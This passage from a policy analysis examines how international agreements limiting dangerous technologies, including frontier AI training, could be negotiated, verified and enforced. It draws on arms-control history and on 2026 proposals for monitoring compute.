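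Side payments reward restraint instead. They are most useful when governments disagree about the danger, as in the earlier example where A feared a 50 percent chance of disaster and B only 5 percent. B expected 3.8 from going ahead alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so a payment of 0.9 would be enough to persuade it to hold back. A would be left with 2.1, much better than the 0.5 it could expect from a race and slightly better than the 2 from going ahead alone. Payments can also be shared benefits, such as access to medicines or safe AI systems. Sharing the winner's gains would work like lower enmity in the race model, where halving *e* cut the risk among five fully informed teams from 67 to 45 percent. But paying countries to stop gives others a reason to start dangerous programs so that they will be paid too.

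A third device is a commitment that takes effect only once enough others have made it. Anthropic made its promise alone, so its rivals could carry on while it bore the disadvantage. If it had promised to pause only once four named competitors had promised the same, it would have risked nothing by going first. The company moved toward this idea in June 2026, when it said the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, and that it would help build the systems for a credible pause. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

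Conditional commitments solve the main problem of an assurance game, which is that nobody wants to hold back alone. They don't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each party would still gain by cheating after the agreement took effect. Anthropic acknowledged in its June post that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" (quoted in *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026)). An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore also need trade penalties or payments.

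It is also difficult to decide how many other countries need to join. If every country able to build the technology must join first, any one of them can block the agreement or demand large concessions for signing. If the agreement starts with fewer, countries outside it can overtake the members. For frontier AI, the United States and China might be enough to start, since their companies build most of the leading models. As a first step, the White House moved in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, but it could help build the trust that a stricter agreement would need.

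## Whether cheating can be detected

A limit on a dangerous technology requires much more trust than a hotline does. States have rarely accepted inspectors, though sending them is the obvious way to check that a rival is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see enough to help their own side attack.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

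A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, so fear of cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman built a model to explain why states refuse such inspections. In the model, country A wants to prevent country B from developing a new weapon. In each round, B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to work on the weapon secretly. The work costs B *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when B admits inspectors. A rewards B's restraint with a better settlement of their disputes, and withdraws the reward if it catches B cheating.

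B will comply only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the condition is

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

*G* is what B would gain from having the weapon. *S* is the value the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most A can offer. The term in brackets is the chance that the cheating becomes known, either because B finishes the weapon or because A detects the work.

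If *λ* is 10 percent, *k* is 1, *S* is 10 and *G* is 50, the condition holds when *τ* is at least 33 percent. If the weapon were worth 100 to B, *τ* would have to be at least 89 percent. A complete ban on nuclear weapons would therefore need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs would matter far more if nobody else had any.

B also has to be safe from A. Inspections might reveal B's weak points, and beyond some level of openness A would do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. If that level corresponded to a *τ* of 60 percent, the two countries could agree to ban the first weapon but not the second. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

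### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents plot against him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived, because they were large enough to hide weapons work. They also wanted access to the security service that guarded him, because it had concealed the programs.

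Almost all the obstructed visits involved such places, which supports this explanation. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe the war would not have happened without the trade-off, but this is less certain, because Iraq planned to resume its programs once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on armies and air forces were harder to check because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspections could have shown France that British stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France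 might then have stopped relying on British protection.

Coe and Vaynman think inspections could have worked, since the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War and considered the supervision effective. But *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how hard it was for inspectors to tell what the machines in some 7,000 German factories were for. One firm produced artillery while claiming to develop railway equipment.

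During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could monitor from outside. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. A treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections because the launchers were mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories, and the final treaty of 1987 restricted access. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring neutrons, which revealed few other secrets.

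The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. States also had other reasons to arm, so the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. The cases are good evidence that the problem is common, but we can't tell from them how many more agreements states would have made without it.

### Two properties of a technology

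Vaynman and Volpe use two measures to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they will see more secrets if the technology is also highly integrated.

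Vaynman and Volpe assembled a dataset of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. Some changed over time, which gave 29 cases:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements were easiest here. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. States often agreed, but avoided or restricted inspections. |
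| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements succeeded with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. Almost all attempts failed. |

Cheating is hardest to detect when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart (low distinguishability) and the technology is widely used for both (high integration). Anti-satellite weapons are an example. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also have sabotaged it, and satellites served many military and commercial purposes. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the United States refused. Checking what each spacecraft could do would have required inspections that the United States considered too revealing. Three rounds of talks failed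 between 1978 and 1989.

The pattern is plausible, but the categories leave room for judgment. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology received the same ratings: military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology is little used by the armed forces but widely used by industry. Yet states agreed to inspections for chemical weapons but not for biological ones. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry was already heavily regulated and had fewer secrets left to protect, while biotechnology companies strongly opposed inspections. This explanation is sensible, but it depends on the politics of each industry as well as on the two measures.

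The two studies share an author, Vaynman, but they also explain the 1972 missile agreement differently. The earlier one attributes it to better satellites. The later one emphasizes that military missiles had moved into underground silos and no longer resembled space rockets. Both changes probably helped make the agreement possible.

### When politics creates an opening

Rivals can go from refusing an agreement to signing one even when the technology has not changed for years. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that this shift often follows political upheaval inside a rival country, such as a change of leader or public unrest, which makes other governments less sure of their beliefs about that country.

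This can lead to an agreement in two ways. States that had cooperated informally may "hedge" by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that had expected each other to cheat may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring. For example, a government that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat has little reason to negotiate. If a new leader in the rival state lowers that to 60 percent, the government still expects cheating, but a closely monitored agreement may now be worth trying. Three months before the 1987 missile treaty, President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate.

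Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval makes such agreements more likely on average. Upheaval can also destroy them. Political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon the interwar naval limits. Negotiators should have inspection methods ready before a chance for an agreement appears, because it may not last.

### Comparing the four technologies

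Civilian and military **uranium enrichment** are hard to distinguish, because the same plant can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. But the plants are large and few, and an inspector inside one learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces, so countries can tolerate intrusive inspection. Converting the material into a bomb is much harder to monitor, because it takes less space and could happen at many military bases. The 2015 agreement with Iran therefore provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but no monitoring of military bases.

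Pathogen laboratories are much harder to monitor. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors would have to examine many sites closely, which could expose valuable commercial research.

**Nanotechnology** is not in the dataset, but Vaynman and Volpe rate 3D printing as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. The molecular factory that Drexler imagined would probably deserve the same rating if anyone built it, since one small machine could make many civilian and military products. Freitas's heat-sensing satellites would detect only replicators that had already escaped.

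**AI training** also looks unpromising on these measures. Vaynman and Volpe give the same poor ratings to semiconductors and high-performance computers, and they expected international control of military AI to fail. But these problems apply mainly to agreements that ban military AI and permit civilian AI. A limit on all very large training runs would be easier to check because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for, but it would also restrict useful civilian work. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar tradeoff from the interwar period, when banning all motor vehicles would have made tanks easy to detect but would have sacrificed civilian transport.

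### Whether AI has facilities to inspect

Frontier models are now trained in facilities, so Hughes's remark that a "facility" was irrelevant to AI no longer applies to their training. Daley describes a training cluster as an industrial installation with thousands of advanced chips that needs power, cooling and fast connections. The chips also come from a concentrated supply chain, which makes them easier to track. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months and grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years.

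This growth has made training much easier to detect. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts, an amount that a large office building can use. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips drawing 700 watts each would need 70 megawatts for the chips alone, more than 450 times as much as BLOOM.

Better algorithms gradually weaken this advantage. Suppose that each year they halve the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the maximum computation allowed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit a little over four years after GPT-4. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to cover many smaller sites. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities without any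 new training, by computing for longer when they answer a question.

Inspecting data centers also does nothing to control copies of open models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, other people can copy and adapt the model with far less hardware than its training required. Hughes's remark therefore still holds for much of the use of existing models. Inspectors also need to detect a prohibited training run before it ends, because afterwards the developer can copy that model too.

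### Proposals for checking an AI agreement

Existing rules rely on what companies report about themselves. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks, but Ansari notes that no independent technical system checks the figures companies report. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

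*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors have to check that the declared uses of AI chips are accurately described and permitted, and that there are no undeclared uses. The second part includes looking for hidden data centers, which equipment at known sites cannot rule out.

*Site inspection.* *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the institute's draft, would require continuous on-site checks at declared computing clusters. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could compare this with measurements of power, heat and network activity. The draft cites the precedent of American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without government inspectors present. Inspectors could count chips with little new technology but would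 need better tools to confirm what the chips were doing.

*Declared training runs.* Daley considers a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would continue developing AI but declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Companies would keep records that revealed any tampering, and a joint technical body would compare them with lists of chips and could request access to a site. The agreement would warn each country of the other's progress but would not limit capabilities. A country that expected a small lead to bring permanent dominance would have little reason to join.

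*Chip records.* Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Future chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to convince a foreign government. One proposal would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, with up to 40,000 transistors per block. The blocks would take up little space, since they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The main obstacle is building and testing a version that rival governments would trust.

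The methods differ greatly in maturity:

| Evidence | What it would show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | In use, but they do not cover companies' own data centers |
| Power and heat | That a large site exists, and roughly how much computing it does | Good enough for rough estimates |
| Patterns of chip activity | Whether a job looks like AI training | Works when operators cooperate |
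| Data passing between chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Early designs |
| Secure counters in chips | How many operations each chip performed | Needs years of research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | False declarations, hidden sites or secret training runs | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

Detection software that works well in the laboratory can still raise many false alarms in practice. According to Ansari, software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network activity. Suppose a country runs 10,000 large computing jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors could use the software to decide where to look, but not as proof of a violation.

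Sampling could reduce the work of checking declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating part of a declared computation to see whether it gives the same result. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a post on an online forum, proposes that operators commit to their records in advance and that inspectors check some at random. If 1 percent of the records were false and inspectors could recognize a false one, checking 300 at random would give them about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one.

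Much of the research on verifying how AI chips are used is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the electric current flowing into a chip can confirm what the chip is doing. It used measurements from one Nvidia H200, whereas frontier training uses thousands of chips at once. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record network traffic for later checks. The device is so far only a schematic design, and it does not address undeclared sites.

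Baker and colleagues propose combining six kinds of evidence: security features in chips, network monitoring, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 88 percent (1 − 0.7⁶). For the last three, which rely on people and are closest to ready, it would be 66 percent. The true figures are unknown, and the methods could fail together. Whistleblowers and interviews, for instance, depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

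### Protecting secrets during inspections

AI inspections would face the same trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets as earlier arms control. A single data center may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and records of its activity could reveal how a company trains its models or how much computing power a government could mobilize.

Cryptography might provide something like the neutron detector. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, proposes installing special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers and analyzing the evidence confidentially in a separate data center that both sides have checked.

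Fujimoto and Benz object that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, while no comparable test can reliably detect harmful behavior in an AI system before it happens. This is a serious objection to an agreement that bans dangerous models. It matters less for a limit on training, because inspectors would only have to measure computation.

Daley fears that secrecy and suspicion could reinforce each other. A government worried about spying would share less data, which would make its rival less certain that it was complying and lead the rival's politicians to demand more access. Better AI analysis might not help, because it could extract more secrets as well as more evidence of cheating from the same data.

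Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Joint experiments could settle some technical questions before negotiations begin. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust. A scientific group did similar work on nuclear tests for two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

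Secure counters may also come too late. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be in enough chips. If work had started in April 2026, they would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments could require to install them. The earlier study *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion, that preparation could make the foreseeable problems no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed. The preparation it called for, including secure and affordable ways to check hardware, is still incomplete.

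*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to an AI dialogue along with the incident hotline. Two months later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the two presidents wanted humans to control major military decisions, but that neither side had explained how this would work. Such a promise would be very hard to verify, because inspectors would need access to weapons and command systems. Declarations of large training runs would be a more practical start. Inspectors could check them roughly with billing records, power measurements and interviews at known data centers, but would still depend on national intelligence to find hidden data centers.

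## What international agreements have achieved

Inspectors can only report cheating, so an agreement changes what governments do only if they expect a report to have consequences. The best evidence on this comes from the more than 250,000 treaties that countries have concluded, most of which have little to do with catastrophe.

### The broadest study

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a Canadian professor of global health law, and his colleagues published the first attempt to combine all the statistical research on whether treaties work. They searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*.

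The studies measured different things, from trade flows to torture. To compare them, the team converted each result to a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). Suppose one treaty appears to have cut pollution by 6 percent with a standard error of 2, and another appears to have cut torture by 10 percent with a standard error of 10. The first result has a z of 3 and the second a z of 1, even though the second effect is larger. Treaties therefore score higher when researchers can measure their effects precisely.

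The team found measurable progress toward the intended goals only for treaties on trade and finance, and not for those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties may even have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labor, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was not about children, was associated with less. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

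The researchers also compared four features a treaty can include: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, which included financial sanctions and expulsion from the treaty's institutions, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside those two areas are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" without enforcement.

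Oversight and transparency made no difference, although arms control negotiators argue about them more than almost anything else. In Coe and Vaynman's model, deterrence depends on the chance of exposure multiplied by the harm exposure would do to the government, so inspections and penalties do little without each other. The lack of effect from oversight and transparency is therefore good evidence against relying on inspections alone, but only weak evidence that a treaty with penalties could do without them.

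### Why the average can mislead

The effects of treaties are hard to measure because governments choose which ones to join. For example, 90 countries with no interest in nuclear weapons might join a treaty against them, while ten that want to keep the option open stay out. If five of those ten then build a bomb, half of the non-members have one and none of the members do, so the treaty looks fully effective even though it changed nobody's behavior.

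The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain currency payments mostly kept that promise. Jana von Stein replied that the governments most likely to keep it were the ones that made it. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered that a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and hold them to their commitment later. They added that the selection of willing governments explained little of the difference between the two sets of results.

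Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. If the countries with the most pollution are the most eager to sign a pollution agreement, members will look more polluted than non-members even if the agreement is working.

The same problem affects the finding about enforcement. Governments accept harsh penalties more readily when they expect to comply anyway, so treaties with penalties might have done well without the penalties. I would be surprised if that explained the whole effect, but the studies can't rule it out.

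Security treaties are especially hard to study statistically. There is only one Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nobody can observe a world without it. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are no later nuclear wars whose causes could be compared. A finding of no measurable effect is therefore weaker evidence against arms control treaties than against treaties on subjects with thousands of observations, such as tariffs. For technologies that could cause a global catastrophe, individual cases are more informative than the average effect across treaties.

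### Nuclear weapons

The first and most ambitious attempt was a plan that the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

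The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with existing bombs destroyed first and controls introduced afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto, and it was secretly working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

No arms treaty since the Baruch Plan has had enforcement as strong on paper. Hoffman's team could not count the plan as a failure because it never became a treaty, which weakens the advice to insist on penalties. Negotiators do face a choice between a stricter treaty and one more likely to be adopted. In an invented example, a strict treaty would cut a danger by 80 percent but has a 10 percent chance of adoption, while a weaker one would cut it by 20 percent and has a 60 percent chance. The expected reduction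 is 8 percent for the strict treaty and 12 percent for the weak one.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, as long as they negotiated in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the IAEA, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Almost every country has joined. Besides the original five, four countries have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

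The IAEA's inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. The agency assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, and it tries to notice in time if that much goes missing. Until the 1990s, inspectors looked almost entirely at what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, partly at a site they had been visiting. A 1997 model agreement gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it.

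The agency can't punish violations. Its board reports them to the Security Council, and the consequences then depend on the most powerful states. During the Cold War, the United States stopped secret weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan by pressuring both governments, which relied on it for protection. North Korea had less to lose, and it has kept its weapons through two decades of UN sanctions. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. The attacks damaged the program, but inspectors lost access to the bombed sites and could no longer monitor it as well.

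President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. It is uncertain how much of the difference is due to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes the pessimists' view that countries joined because they had little or no intention of building a bomb, and that a "scrap of paper" can't restrain a state that fears for its security. Statistical studies have reached different results, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* argues that other factors may have done more to limit proliferation than the treaty's mere existence.

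American protection of allies and the cost of producing bomb material were probably two of those factors. But the pessimists underrate the treaty's contribution. Without the treaty's inspections, the United States would have known less about what its allies were doing, and a government that wanted to stay non-nuclear would have had no good way to prove it to a nervous neighbor.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and they exchanged detailed data about their forces. Both met the limits by the 2018 deadline. The only penalty for a breach was that the other side could stop complying too.

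This was enough while relations were tolerable. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after invading Ukraine. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the limits, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor. It had worked for most of the time it was in force, but even full compliance left each country with enough warheads to cause a global catastrophe.

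### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 have nearly the same members, and each bans a whole class of weapons. The main difference is that only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council. Any of the council's five permanent members can block an investigation, and the Soviet Union was one of them. It was also one of the three governments that administered the convention's membership. In the years after signing, it built a biological weapons program whose laboratories and factories employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the scale of the program only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and the Soviet Union faced almost no consequences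 for the deception.

The draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States rejected in 2001, would have created an inspectorate. Countries would have had to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits to them, and members could have requested an investigation of a suspected breach. Biology would still have been hard to monitor, but the declarations would have given inspectors an initial list of laboratories to check.

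In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried again to strengthen it, including its verification, by setting up a working group. The group decides by consensus and had not agreed on a verification system by the end of 2025. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI. Berman argued in April 2026 that governments don't need to renegotiate the convention to make use of it. They could clarify that the convention, or a 2004 Security Council resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, already requires them to make DNA suppliers screen orders. But she expected even this to be difficult in the current political climate.

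The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Its inspectors watched members destroy all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 metric tons. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, although no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

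Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade the most dangerous listed chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies lobbied for ratification in 1997 partly because they feared losing exports under this rule. The major powers also gave up little of military value by joining, because gas is not very effective against troops with masks and protective suits.

The threat of force led Syria to give up most of its chemical weapons stockpile, but neither inspections nor bombing reliably prevented further attacks. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It then handed over about 1,300 tons of chemicals for destruction. Investigators later blamed Syrian forces for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Russia used its veto to end one of the investigations.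 The United States and its allies bombed Syrian targets, and the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Every UN member has joined, and countries have phased out about 98 percent of these substances.

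Rich countries had unusually good incentives to adopt the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the limits would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country took part. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a rich country therefore had good reason to act whatever the others did.

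Poorer countries had less to gain, so the treaty gave them extra time and a fund to pay for new equipment. It also barred members from trading the restricted chemicals with countries that stayed out. The threat of these trade bans worked so well that members rarely had to impose them, so a statistical study that looked only for imposed sanctions would miss most of the threat's effect.

Air measurements can also reveal cheating without factory inspections. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

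### What the successes share

| Agreement | What it restricted | How others could check | What a breach could cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | All dangerous atomic work | An international authority would manage the work | Punishment that no veto could stop | Never adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons, except in five countries | IAEA inspections and national intelligence | Sanctions, loss of an ally's protection or attack | Nine nuclear-armed states, fewer than Kennedy feared |
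| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | A complaint to the Security Council, subject to veto | Large secret Soviet program |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy ozone | Air measurements and production reports | Loss of trade and aid | About 98 percent phased out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | Inspections of stockpiles and industry | Loss of voting rights, sanctions or, for Syria, air strikes | Declared stockpiles destroyed, but some later attacks |
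| New START (2010) | Deployed long-range nuclear forces | Satellites, shared data and inspections | The other side could stop complying | Both sides met the limits, but the treaty expired in 2026 |

The successful agreements restricted physical things that outsiders could count or detect. They also gave the main powers a reason to stay in, whether that was healthier citizens, predictable rivals or continued trade. The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that most members had little interest in keeping, but it had no means of catching a country that did want them.

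Penalties mattered in most of the successes, and they usually came from trading partners, allies and rivals with their own reasons to impose them. An independent world authority rarely did so, which qualifies Hughes's argument for a global regulator with the power to punish. The IAEA is a good model for inspection, but its enforcement has always depended on governments that could refuse to act.

Six famous cases can't show which feature of an agreement matters most. The Montreal Protocol had substitutes, subsidies, trade penalties and a gas that anyone could measure, so nobody can say how well it would have worked with only two of these. The biological and chemical weapons conventions offer a clearer comparison, but chemical plants are also easier to inspect than laboratories.

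An agreement on frontier AI could copy part of the pattern. Inspectors can count large clusters of chips, and so few companies make the best chips that members could refuse to supply outsiders, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with non-members. But the incentives are far worse, because there is no harmless substitute for a more capable model. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so it has less trade left that it could threaten to cut off, though it could offer to relax those controls in return for restraint.

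### The AI initiatives of 2026

None of the multilateral AI initiatives of 2026 yet limits what anyone may build. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the two with the widest membership, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarizes research but is not allowed to tell governments what to do. The Dialogue lets governments and others exchange views. Neither covers military AI, and the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members. The panel could still make it easier to agree on restraint if it narrowed the disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

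The Paris Call of November 9 contains more specific promises. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves each company much discretion. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signers promise to share information about serious incidents.

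The declaration is a political promise with no penalties or inspectors. It relies on safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, so a country with weak rules could sign without tightening them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacks enforcement power.

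The first list of Paris Call signatories had six governments and ten companies, and Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) described it as open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list from the next day added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google, Meta, China or the United States, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The Paris Call therefore covers two of the leading developers but not the two governments that could regulate most of them.

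Hoffman's results give supporters of the Paris Call some encouragement. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found larger effects than those that measured from ratification, and studies that measured from when the treaty took legal force found no effect. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave. If so, a declaration could do some good without legal force. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, and the Paris Call can't have this effect on governments that didn't join it.

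The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva had the opposite problem. The United States and Russia both took part, and the forum decides by consensus, so either could block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules for machines that can kill without human control. On November 21, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Any resulting rules could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The decision does not stop governments from building the weapons in the meantime.

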